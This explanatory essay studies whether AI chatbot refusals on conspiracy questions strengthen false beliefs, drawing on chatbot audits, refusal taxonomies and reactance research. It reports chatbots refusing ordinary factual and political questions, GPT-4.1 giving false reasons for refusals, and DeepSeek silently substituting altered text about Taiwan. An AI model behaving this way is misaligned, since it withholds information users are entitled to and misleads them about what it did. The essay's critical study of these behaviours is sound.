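# How AI refusals can strengthen the beliefs they were meant to avoid engaging

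## The question, and the terms it needs

Companies build AI chatbots to sometimes decline to discuss a claim, or change the subject, as a precaution against spreading something false. A refusal here means any reply that doesn't give the user what they asked for, however it is worded. A person who asks about a rumour and gets no answer might come away believing it more firmly, because the refusal angers them or looks like a cover-up.

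Suppose a woman has read online that Donald Trump staged the July 2024 attempt on his own life. She asks a chatbot whether that is true, and it replies, "I can't help with that." *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) tested seven chat systems in November 2024 with questions about nine conspiracy theories, including this one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave near-identical stock replies to 36 of the questions. One began "I can't help with that right now" and suggested Google Search. Meta's head of global policy, Kaplan (2024), explained in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the company had programmed its chatbot to give a generic non-answer about the shooting, because chatbots are unreliable on breaking news and conflicting accounts were circulating.

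Cercone and Swann (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that social media users were accusing Meta's AI tool of hiding information about the attempt. This shows that suspicion followed a refusal, but not that a belief grew stronger, since nobody recorded what the accusers thought about the shooting before they asked.

AI chatbots today usually engage with false claims rather than refuse to discuss them. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, for the American broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) tried falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia on popular chatbots, which mostly debunked them. But chatbots still refuse to discuss some political subjects, and many people already suspect that someone is lying to them about those subjects.

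### What can follow a refusal

The woman may become more confident than she was at the start that Trump staged the shooting. This is the strong claim, and what people usually mean when they say that refusals backfire.

Her belief may also stay the same when a good answer would have weakened it. If the belief is false, this is a missed correction, which is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. She may also trust the chatbot less and discount what it later tells her about other subjects. Or she may take her question to a search engine, a forum or another chatbot.

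Researchers have to measure these four outcomes separately, because any of them can occur without the others. A user can be annoyed with a chatbot without changing her beliefs. She can leave for a search engine and find a good debunking there, in which case the refusal did her little harm. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that Gemini's avoidance might work if it discourages a user from asking, but might do harm if she turns to Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. In their audit, one version of Grok directed users to websites promoting the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job.

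They also warn that bluntly shutting a question down may be nearly as harmful as endorsing the theory. They support this with research on corrections that backfire, but elsewhere in the paper they describe that finding as disputed, and a correction is different from a refusal. Their audit recorded what chatbots wrote and involved no human users.

Studies that do include users tend to measure something other than belief. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate chatbot replies for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the system again. Such ratings are relevant to trust, and perhaps to whether people stop using a chatbot, but they cannot show whether anyone became more convinced of a false claim.

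The size of a missed correction depends on what the chatbot would have said instead. Kaplan admitted that Meta AI, in a small number of cases, kept answering and sometimes asserted that the assassination attempt had never happened. A user who got a refusal was better off than one who got that false claim. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 12.9 points, and those in which it argued for one raised belief by 11.9 points.

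### Two routes to a stronger belief

One proposed explanation is anger. Reactance is the unpleasant urge to restore a freedom that a person feels someone has threatened or taken away. The woman assumed she could ask about whatever she liked, and a machine told her she couldn't. Reactance theory, which psychologists developed long before chatbots, predicts that she may want the forbidden thing more and may cling to the view she feels steered away from, even if she hasn't reasoned about the shooting at all.

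The other route is the inference of suppression: the conclusion that someone withheld the information because it is true and they want it hidden. A calm person can draw it. The chatbot talks freely about almost everything else, so she may wonder why it won't discuss this. Corporate caution or a technical limit would explain the refusal, but so would a cover-up, and if she already finds a cover-up plausible, she may see the refusal as evidence of one. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight that evidence deserves.

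The inference does not always favour the conspiracy theory. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov website. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that when asked about the 2020 presidential election, the chatbot at first pointed out that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The newspaper left open whether the administration had changed the settings, but the headline of Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) stated that the White House had made the chatbot stop. Someone who saw the earlier answer could reasonably suspect the government of hiding the fact that the election was sound. Someone who never saw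 it, and who thinks the election was stolen, could take the refusal as a sign that officials are hiding the fraud. The inference depends on who the user thinks is hiding something and what they would want to hide.

The two routes call for different remedies. If anger is what strengthens the belief, respectful wording should help. A respectful reply takes the question seriously, does not scold, and leaves the user free to look further. Researchers already study how the wording of advice affects people's reactions. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) assigned people to a chatbot with one of three feedback styles, including a direct and a polite one, and compared the reactance each style provoked when the chatbot objected to a choice such as a very salty meal.

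Courtesy does much less to reduce suspicion, because a polite refusal withholds as much as a rude one. A reason that the user finds believable might help, as might the information itself, but even a reason may not be enough. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) gave people government documents about a plane crash with passages apparently blacked out. In their second experiment, they added a note explaining that the government had removed the passages to protect aviation safety and national security. Readers of those documents still believed in a conspiracy more than readers of copies without redactions did. A company that tested only the tone of its refusals could therefore reduce complaints without reducing suspicion.

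### Kinds of refusal

Zheng and colleagues sort replies by how they decline, in a scheme they adapted partly from Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*. With slightly plainer names, and with examples for the question about the shooting, the kinds are these:

- Bare refusal: gives no reason. "I can't answer that."
- Explained refusal: states a reason. "I can't answer that, because I have no reliable information about events this recent."
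- Redirection: sends the user to another topic, source or service. "I can't discuss that, but you could try a search engine."
- Partial answer: gives general information and leaves out part of what the user asked. "A gunman fired at Trump at a rally in July 2024, and many theories about it circulate online."

Actual replies mix redirection with explanation. Gemini's stock reply sent users to Google Search and also explained that Google was still working on how the chatbot should discuss elections and politics.

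Studies disagree about whether partial answers, which they call partial compliance, are refusals. Zheng and colleagues count them as refusals and define them as deliberately vague replies that look cooperative and give no notice that anything is missing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates partial compliance from refusal and defines it as a reply that delivers a recognisable part of the task. The difference matters for belief because a user who doesn't notice the gap has no reason to get angry or draw conclusions from it, while one who does may well find a disguised omission more suspicious than a plain refusal.

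Refusals that give a reason can be divided further by the kind of reason. Li and colleagues distinguish a lack of ability or knowledge ("I don't have information about that"), a company rule ("My guidelines don't allow me to discuss elections") and a moral objection ("It would be wrong to spread rumours about an attempted murder"). *Cannot or Should Not?* distinguishes only between what a model cannot do and what it should not do. Drawing on older work about how people excuse themselves, Li and colleagues argue that inability leaves responsibility with the speaker, a rule assigns it to an outside authority, and a moral objection places it on the person who asked. A moral objection would probably provoke more anger than the other reasons, and a company rule would probably feed suspicion, because it confirms that somebody is deciding what the user may hear. Both predictions are guesses, because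 Li and colleagues examined only the models' replies.

A chatbot's refusal can come from its language model or from a separate filter. A model learns during training to decline certain requests, and it composes those refusals as it composes any other reply, so it can mention the question, give a reason and suggest something else. A filter is separate software that screens the exchange and blocks it, and the user may then see only an error notice or a fixed sentence. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that filters blocked 2% of the requests. They call such a block "in some ways a maximally bare refusal", since the model writes none of it. The two kinds of refusal can be hard to tell apart from the outside. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded from Gemini's repeated sentences that Google had deliberately engineered the caution, but a repeated sentence could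 come from training or from a filter. The difference matters for improving refusals because a model can learn to fit its refusal to the question, whereas a filter's fixed notice is the same for everyone.

The reason for a refusal also matters. Much of the research concerns refusals over danger, such as when a user asks for help with a violent crime. These refusals withhold a method and give the user little reason to revise her view of any disputed fact. Meta's silence about the shooting was a refusal over uncertainty, and the later America.gov reply appeared to be a refusal over controversy. Both withheld a judgment about whether something is true, which leaves far more room for suspicion. Findings about dangerous requests may therefore not apply well to questions about conspiracies.

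Danger is only one reason not to do what a user asks. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lists incomplete, unsupported and indeterminate requests alongside unsafe ones. The Allen Institute for AI's summary of that work, *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, gives the example of a user who asks for the names of Earth's two moons. The sensible reply is that Earth has only one. Many questions about conspiracies also rest on a false premise. In one prompt, FitzGerald and colleagues asked why Trump and Musk had got away with rigging the 2024 election. A chatbot can reject that premise and still tell the user what is known.

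### Control groups and effect sizes

To find out whether a refusal changes a belief, experimenters compare people who were refused with a control group of similar people, ideally assigned at random, who go through the same procedure but aren't refused. Without a control group, experimenters couldn't tell whether the people who were refused would have held the same belief anyway.

The first experiment by Nyhan and colleagues shows how much the result depends on which groups are compared. It concerned TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996 after a fault ignited vapour in a fuel tank. Some people believe a US Navy missile brought it down. About 2,500 people read a short article giving both accounts. One group then read three official documents supporting the fuel-tank explanation. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so that they looked censored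 but had no words missing. The control group read old recipes. Everyone then rated several statements about the crash, and the researchers averaged each person's ratings into a score from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning stronger conspiracy belief.

| What the group read | Average conspiracy belief | Share above the midpoint of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes (control) | 2.60 | 26% |
| Clean documents | 2.32 | 18% |
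| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% |

Belief was higher among people who read the documents with black boxes than among those who read the clean documents. But it was no higher than among people who read recipes instead of documents (2.52 against 2.60, a difference small enough to be chance). The result is a missed correction, because the boxes cancelled about 70% of the correction that the clean documents achieved. A report that compared only the two document groups would have seemed to prove the strong claim.

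A study of chatbot refusals needs the same three groups: one that is refused, one that is answered and one that chats about something unrelated. Ideally, it should also measure belief beforehand, which Nyhan and colleagues did not do for Flight 800. The parallel is imperfect because their readers still received all the evidence, while a refused user may receive none.

Raw differences are hard to compare across studies, because one study scores belief from 1 to 6 and another from 0 to 100. A standardised effect size puts them on a common scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the Flight 800 experiment, the two document groups differed by 0.19 points before rounding and the standard deviation was 1.26, so the effect size was 0.19 / 1.26, or 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2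 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A small effect can still matter when many people are involved. In this experiment, it corresponded to a rise from 18% to 24% in the share of readers who leaned towards the conspiracy.

The GPT-4o conversations that lowered belief by 12.9 points had a standardised effect of 1.11, which is large by the same rule. Dividing 12.9 by 1.11 gives a standard deviation of about 11.6 points. A standardised effect depends on which spread is used, so this result does not mean the conversations were seven times as powerful as black boxes. People's beliefs usually differ from one another far more than they shift in a single conversation, so dividing by the spread of the shifts gives a larger effect than dividing by the spread of the beliefs. Zheng and colleagues use a different measure, eta squared, which is the share of all the variation in people's ratings that one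 factor accounts for. It runs from 0 to 1, and the rule of thumb above does not apply to it.

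## How chatbots refuse, and on which questions

In a study published in August 2026, Li and colleagues counted how often chatbots give each kind of reason when they refuse a harmful request, such as one for a tutorial on paralysing someone with a knife. They sent 200 prompts to each of 16 models and collected 3,200 replies. Of the prompts, 132 came from a standard safety test and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. The prompts asked for help with 14 kinds of harm, and none asked whether a disputed claim is true.

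Li and colleagues classify each reply in three layers. They first record whether the model did all, part or none of the task, judging by what the reply contains because a model sometimes announces a refusal and then does the task anyway. If the model did none of the task, they record the reason it gave, if any. Finally, they record whether the wording rejects the request explicitly or implicitly, and which of eleven features it adds, such as an apology, a criticism of the request or an offer of other help. Another model, GPT-5.5, classified the replies. On 100 replies that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, it matched their labels for 95% of actions and 94% of reasons, but it was less reliable on some features of wording.

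The models refused outright 77% of the time. They refused 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. The reasons they gave were very uneven:

| Reason given | Share of outright refusals |
|---|---|
| Moral objection | 70% |
| None (bare refusal) | 23% |
| Company rule | 6% |
| Lack of ability or knowledge | 1% |

These averages combine older and newer models, which refused differently. The three oldest models in the study usually gave no reason. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models gave none in 68% and 77% of theirs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, gave a moral reason 92% of the time. Refusing without a reason therefore seems more common among older models, at least for harmful requests.

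"Moral objection" here covers any reply that points to harm, impropriety or illegality, whether it scolds the user or only mentions that something is against the law. Li and colleagues found that models often condemned the request as wrong. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals did this.

The refusals were also blunt. About 90% rejected the request explicitly, only 3% gave an explanation first, and none included a hedge such as "I'm not sure I should". Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to 0–4%. Still, the models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals, and in 39% they supplied a safer alternative in the same reply.

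Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, examined the moral language of refusals in more detail, again using requests that chatbots treat as unsafe. The refusals opened with an apology, then made the matter sound more serious by advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Together with the figures on apologies, this suggests that newer models have dropped the apology but kept the moral advice.

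A moral reason would be an odd reply to someone who only wants to know whether Trump staged the shooting. Gemini's stock reply mentioned its own mistakes, which is a claim of inability, and the America.gov chatbot cited what sounded like a rule. Only 7% of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied gave reasons of these two kinds, so the usual mix of reasons may be quite different for contested claims.

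### Contested claims

FitzGerald and colleagues published the journal version of their audit in March 2026 but collected the replies between 30 October and 16 December 2024. They questioned ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity and two versions of Grok, one of them in a joking "Fun Mode". They posed as a "casually curious" person who had seen a rumour and wanted to find out more. They asked 5 to 15 questions about each conspiracy theory. Some were neutral ("What are chemtrails?") and others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

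Five of the nine theories had circulated for at least 15 years and four concerned recent news. The chatbots treated them very differently:

| Conspiracy theory | Usual treatment across the seven chatbots |
|---|---|
| The 9/11 attacks were an inside job | Rebuttal with facts and reliable sources |
| Barack Obama was born in Kenya | Rebuttal with facts and reliable sources |
| Officials secretly spray harmful substances into the air (chemtrails) | Rebuttal with facts and reliable sources |
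| Democrats created and controlled Hurricane Milton | Rebuttal with facts and reliable sources |
| White populations face a "Great Replacement" | Rebuttal with facts, fewer sources, more open disapproval |
| Haitian immigrants were eating pets | Rebuttal with facts, fewer sources, more open disapproval |
| Trump staged the attempt on his life | Weaker rebuttal |
| Trump or his advisers rigged the 2024 election | Weaker rebuttal |
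| Someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald killed John F. Kennedy | False balance |

False balance means setting a conspiracy theory beside the established account as though the evidence supported both equally. All the chatbots did this to some extent on the Kennedy assassination, and they also encouraged the user to look into the theories. One reply from ChatGPT 4 Mini mentioned possible CIA involvement before it named Oswald. FitzGerald and colleagues partly attributed this to questions about the assassination that are still open.

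The two versions of Grok also offered false balance on other subjects. When asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Fun Mode joked that there was "evidence of smoke" and did not answer directly. But even Fun Mode offered no false balance when a question falsely blamed Israel for 9/11. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded from such contrasts that companies protect some subjects much more carefully than others, above all those where a bad answer would look racist. They had to infer this from the replies because the companies had published no clear policies on conspiracy theories. The finding about disapproval should also be treated with some caution, since the researchers often disagreed about which replies were disapproving.

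Only Gemini refused often. The researchers sampled about a tenth of all the replies, or 63, so each chatbot must have received roughly 90 questions. By that estimate, Gemini gave its stock reply to about two in five, mainly on political subjects. When asked about Hurricane Milton, it answered that there was no scientific evidence that anyone had engineered or controlled the storm. The hurricane had struck Florida only that October, months after the attempt on Trump's life, so a lack of time to establish the facts cannot explain why Gemini debunked one rumour and refused to discuss others. A user who noticed the difference could reasonably ask why Gemini treated politics differently.

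Other chatbots did answer such questions. When one question implied that somebody had told the Secret Service to let the attack on Trump happen, Perplexity replied that there was no evidence of this and blamed failures of security and communication. FitzGerald and colleagues counted this firm correction as disapproving, but it also explained what had gone wrong. Of the seven chatbots, Perplexity most consistently countered theories with facts and pointed to reliable sources.

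The chatbots answered users who already sounded convinced at least as well as other users, countering the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones. But the researchers asked no follow-up questions, so the audit cannot show what happens when a believer keeps arguing or objects to a refusal.

FitzGerald and colleagues advise companies against keeping a list of theories to push back on, because such a list will always lag behind new rumours. They would prefer chatbots to recognise conspiratorial ways of asking, whatever the subject. That would be harder to build, and they suspect that few companies have tried.

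The audit is two years old, and all the models it tested have newer versions. Axel Bruns, one of the researchers, wrote on his website, snurb.info, that chatbots had changed considerably since the study and that someone urgently needed to repeat it. More recent evidence is patchy. Huo's test for NPR suggests that chatbots now refuse less, though the America.gov reply was a refusal about an election.

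### Refusals that come and go

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks whether companies change what their chatbots will discuss, which a single audit cannot show. Every two weeks, it sends the same 3,121 Wikipedia articles, on 421 social issues, to several models, tells each model to repeat the text, and records a refusal if the model declines. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone makes the subject itself the most likely reason for a refusal.

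Between July and September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and its newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The Chinese company DeepSeek's model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Refusals clustered on certain subjects. DeepSeek refused about 31% of articles on topics that are politically sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them. GPT-4.1 most often refused articles about American political figures, and it refused those about Joe Biden more often than those about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

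The percentages come from asking models to copy out articles, so they are weak evidence of how often people encounter refusals in ordinary use. A model that declines to repeat a long text about Biden may still tell a user whether a rumour about him is true. The percentages are better evidence that refusals vary by subject and over time.

In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The researchers had collected no more than ten articles per topic, so the rise amounts to at most four more refusals. Chance could account for some of them, because GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated an article in one round and refused it in another.

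The evidence of a change on abortion is stronger. GPT-5 had not been refusing any articles on the subject, but in early September it refused two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", on the grounds that they contained dangerous medical detail. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the main article on abortion another 100 times, it refused explicitly 88 times and avoided the task without stating a refusal the other 12 times. It never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers.

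OpenAI had not announced a change of policy. Texas legislators passed a bill against distributing abortion pills that same week, and Dai and colleagues wondered whether it was connected to the change they saw in their data, but they could not tell. Their suspicion is a mild form of the inference of suppression. They were studying data and had no conspiracy theory to defend, but without an explanation from the company they could not rule the connection out.

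Models applied their stated reasons for refusing inconsistently. Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, including its refusal to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The article was long, but GPT-4.1 had repeated longer texts in more than 380 other cases. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reproduce its text with attribution. GPT-5 more often cited the risk of spreading unverified claims or defaming someone, but it also applied these reasons unevenly.

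When a language model explains a refusal, the reason it gives is text it has learned to produce and may not describe what caused the refusal. A user who catches a chatbot giving a false reason for refusing a question about the persecution of a minority has better grounds for suspicion than one who gets no reason.

The count leaves out replies in which a model did not repeat the text but also did not say that it was refusing. In some of these, the model summarized or edited the text. When Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek a text about Taiwan, it substituted one that called the island an "inalienable part of China". Part of the drop in refusals between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may therefore reflect a change in how the models refuse.

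Refusals also varied by language. In early tests in February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat text about Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but not in Russian. FitzGerald and colleagues tested only English questions about American events. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to audit how chatbots moderate election questions across languages and across different interfaces to the same model.

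### What OpenAI tells its models to do

In a September 2025 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced that it had changed its prescribed refusal style from flat refusals to "safe completion". A safe completion is meant to meet the need behind a request while leaving out harmful details. It can be a partial answer or a redirection, depending on how the model words it. OpenAI expected the change to make replies more helpful and transparent.

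Dai and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that safe completions can hide the fact that a model is withholding something, so users cannot tell when their access to information has narrowed. Both views can be right about different replies. GPT-5 declined to repeat an article on ethnic stereotypes, explained that it contained derogatory material, and gave a neutral summary, so the user knew that something was missing and why. A user reading DeepSeek's text on Taiwan would not have known that anything was missing.

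Safe completion is a method for handling dangerous requests. A question about whether Trump staged the shooting involves no dangerous instructions, so it comes under other parts of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. One of its principles, set out in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, is "Seek the truth together". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the document bars models from steering users by leaving out important perspectives. On climate policy, for instance, a model should present both the economic and the environmental arguments.

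A rule like that suits a dispute about values, such as how high taxes should be, but applying it to a false factual claim could produce the false balance that FitzGerald and colleagues found on the Kennedy assassination. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026 to clarify how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. Many questions about conspiracies contain such premises, so this revision is more relevant to them than the change in refusal style.

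In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it made as many of its instructions as possible into defaults that users can override, because it wanted to avoid being paternalistic. In response to user complaints, a March 2026 update to one of its models also aimed to cut "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well the models follow it in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

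OpenAI promises to be open with users about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them. It keeps this promise mainly by publishing the Model Spec, a long technical document. Someone who has just read "I can't help with that" is unlikely to look up the relevant passage, and will judge the refusal by whatever reason the reply contains.

The promise covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Other companies build chatbots on the same models and can add their own instructions, including ones about politics. OpenAI encourages these companies to be equally open but does not require it. Maginative reports that OpenAI bars them from presenting a chatbot as neutral while secretly using it to promote an agenda. They may still restrict what a chatbot will discuss, and users usually can't see the instructions that do so.

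## Reactance to being refused

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides reactance into four steps, which are easiest to follow in the case of the woman who asked a chatbot whether Trump had staged the attempt on his life.

The user starts with a freedom, in this case to ask a chatbot about whatever she likes. It counts as a freedom only if she knows about it and feels able to use it. A threat then makes the freedom harder to use, or an elimination rules it out altogether. "I can't help with that" eliminates her freedom to get an answer from this chatbot, though not from others. Either a threat or an elimination arouses reactance, which pushes her to restore the freedom.

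A user who is refused an answer can restore her freedom directly, by rewording her question until the chatbot answers or by asking somewhere else. She can also act indirectly, for instance by encouraging other people to ask, or relieve her discomfort by attacking whoever imposed the restriction. People also tend to find a forbidden option more attractive. In one of Brehm's early experiments, participants rated a record as much more desirable once they learned they could not choose it as a gift.

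This last effect matters most for belief, but it depends on what the woman thinks is forbidden. If she thinks the answer is forbidden, she will want it more, but her belief may not change. The theory predicts a stronger belief only if she feels that someone is steering her away from the belief itself.

The strength of reactance depends on how much the freedom matters to the person, how severe the threat is, and whether the person expected to have the freedom. Someone who asks idly about a rumour has less at stake than someone who has spent months reading about it. When the America.gov chatbot stopped discussing the 2020 election, a user who had received an answer the day before had more reason to expect one, and so to feel deprived, than a newcomer did. A person used to Gemini's refusals on politics may hardly react to another one.

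Some people may also be more prone to reactance than others. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a study in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory provoked more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about this tendency. Researchers disagree about whether such questionnaires measure a real personality trait.

### Measuring anger and counter-argument

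Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from what people did afterwards. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested four ways of measuring it. The one that fit their data best treats reactance as anger combined with negative thoughts, such as arguments against the message. Most researchers who study persuasive messages now use some version of this model.

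*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (Richards, Curcio and Hall, 2025) reports an experiment on reactance. In April 2021, 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 saw a post that appeared to come from the US public health agency. Some read "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine" and others read "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine". Everyone then rated statements such as "The message threatened my freedom to choose" and "While viewing this message, I felt angry" on scales from 1 to 7. The forceful wording raised the average perceived threat from 3.09 to 3.97. People who felt more threatened reported more reactance, and people who reported more reactance viewed the vaccines less favorably.

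The last of these links is the weakest. Richards and colleagues randomly assigned the wording each person read, but they could not randomly assign anger. People who already disliked the vaccines may have been angrier about the post, and the researchers measured attitudes only afterwards.

*Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested the theory's claim that people first perceive a threat to their freedom and then experience reactance. The order could conceivably be reversed, with anger making people see a threat. In an online experiment with 955 people, Zhou and colleagues found strong evidence that the theory's order explained the data better than its logical alternatives. The experiment also showed that even a request for advice can provoke reactance. When the request was not explicit and the adviser thought the other person could have controlled the problem, the adviser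 felt more threatened, became more reactant and gave worse advice.

Researchers at LMU Munich argue that Dillard and Shen's model leaves it unclear how anger and thoughts affect each other. They are developing an alternative in which reactance can lead people to withdraw as well as to fight back. If they are right, a user who closes the chatbot may feel as much reactance as one who argues with it, and a company that counts only complaints would miss the user who left.

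Two teams published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, in 2025. Secondary accounts sometimes confuse them. Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies from 28 articles, and their journal printed the paper in January 2026. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants. Li and Shi report these average correlations:

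| What they compared | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| Forceful wording and reactance overall | .20 |
| Forceful wording and anger | .21 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | .17 |
| Anger and being persuaded | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts and being persuaded | −.18 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. A correlation of .20 corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.4, between small and medium, so forceful wording provokes some reactance, but not a great deal.

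Forceful wording probably affects persuasion much less than it affects anger. If it reduces persuasion only by making people angry, and the anger really causes the resistance, multiplying the two correlations (.21 and −.23) gives about −.05, or a standardised effect of roughly 0.1. This rough estimate fits the meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues, which *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes as finding a consistent but fairly weak link between reactance and persuasion, with results that varied widely between experiments.

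The correlations also show only that angrier people were less persuaded, not that they became more opposed to the message. Many of them may have kept the views they already had, which for a false belief would be a missed correction rather than a strengthening. *Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University news item about Li and Shi's work, goes further than the correlations when it says forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what is requested.

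### Censored speeches

Experiments on censorship are closer to a chatbot's refusal, because the participants expected to hear something and did not. *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) describes an earlier experiment from 1971, in which Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones told students that the dean had censored a speech they would otherwise have heard. The students moved towards the speech's position, whether or not they had agreed with it beforehand.

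Dislike of the dean might also explain this result, because people tend to side with those they like and against those they dislike, which psychologists call cognitive balance. Worchel and Arnold tested this in 1973 by telling some students that a group they liked had censored a speech, and others that a group they disliked had. In both cases the students wanted to hear the speech more and moved towards its position. Reactance could explain why students moved away from a group they liked, but balance could not.

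The 1975 experiment involved 194 students at the University of North Carolina. One speech argued that police should never be allowed on campus, which students generally disagreed with. The other argued for mixed dormitories, which they generally favoured. An experimenter told most of the students that they could not hear the speech because an outside group had objected. The group was either the YM-YWCA, a Christian youth organisation that students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing organisation that they disliked. To make the group look more expert, the experimenter also told half of these students that it had just completed a two-year study of the subject.

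A second experimenter, who did not know what the students had been through, then asked for their opinions in what looked like a separate survey. On this scale, 1 means full agreement with the speech and 21 full disagreement:

| Who censored the speech | Police speech | Dormitory speech |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 16.4 | 7.2 |
| Liked group with expertise | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| Liked group without expertise | 12.4 | 4.9 |
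| Disliked group with expertise | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Disliked group without expertise | 11.5 | 5.0 |

In most conditions, censorship changed the students' attitudes substantially. Those who had disagreed with the police speech ended up roughly neutral, near the scale's midpoint of 11, without hearing any of it.

The exception was when a liked, expert group censored a speech the students already disagreed with. These students wanted to hear the speech less than the control group did, and their opinions did not change significantly. Being liked and expert did not help the group in this way when it censored the dormitory speech, which students agreed with. If chatbots work the same way, a refusal from a trusted and knowledgeable company might strengthen the belief that Trump staged the shooting in someone who already suspects it, but not in someone who doubts it.

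It is hard to say what caused the exception, because the students heard about the group's expertise, its reason and a time limit all at once. When the experimenter described the group as expert, he added that it was blocking the speech only until it had finished analysing its results. Worchel and colleagues concluded that offering reasons would not help a censor, because the students who sided with the liked expert group thought its reasons were no better than those of the same group without expertise. However, they did not compare a good reason with a bad one.

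Students who learned that the YM-YWCA had censored a speech also generally liked the organization less, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Their opinion of the John Birch Society didn't fall when it was the censor, perhaps because they already disliked it or expected it to censor things. A refusal may therefore lower people's opinion of a company they trust more than their opinion of one they already distrust.

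These results are the best support for the strong claim in the research on reactance, but they come from small experiments about campus politics half a century ago. Worchel and colleagues did not measure anger, so the students may instead have inferred that a speech worth censoring must contain a strong argument. Experiments with redacted documents test inferences from withheld information more directly. And since no group heard the speech, nobody can compare the effects of censoring it and playing it.

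### Restrictions that people can escape

People sometimes rationalise a restriction instead of resisting it, persuading themselves that it is sensible or that they never much wanted what it took away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that which response people have depends on whether the restriction is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent.

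In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. Another read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. A control group read nothing about a law. Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and those who thought it might fail viewed them less favourably. The second difference fell just short of statistical significance.

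The pattern was clear only among students who drove often, for whom the two effects were about equally strong and in opposite directions. Students who seldom drove showed neither effect, as the theory predicts when a freedom hardly matters to someone.

The second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought the ban was certain to take effect in the United States cared less about using their phones than the control group did. Those who thought it might fail cared more, whether it had a quite small or a reasonable chance of failing. When the ban applied to India instead, these differences disappeared. Participants read the same facts about the ban in both versions, so Laurin and colleagues concluded that people were responding to a threat to their own freedom and not just inferring from the officials' doubts that the ban was a bad idea.

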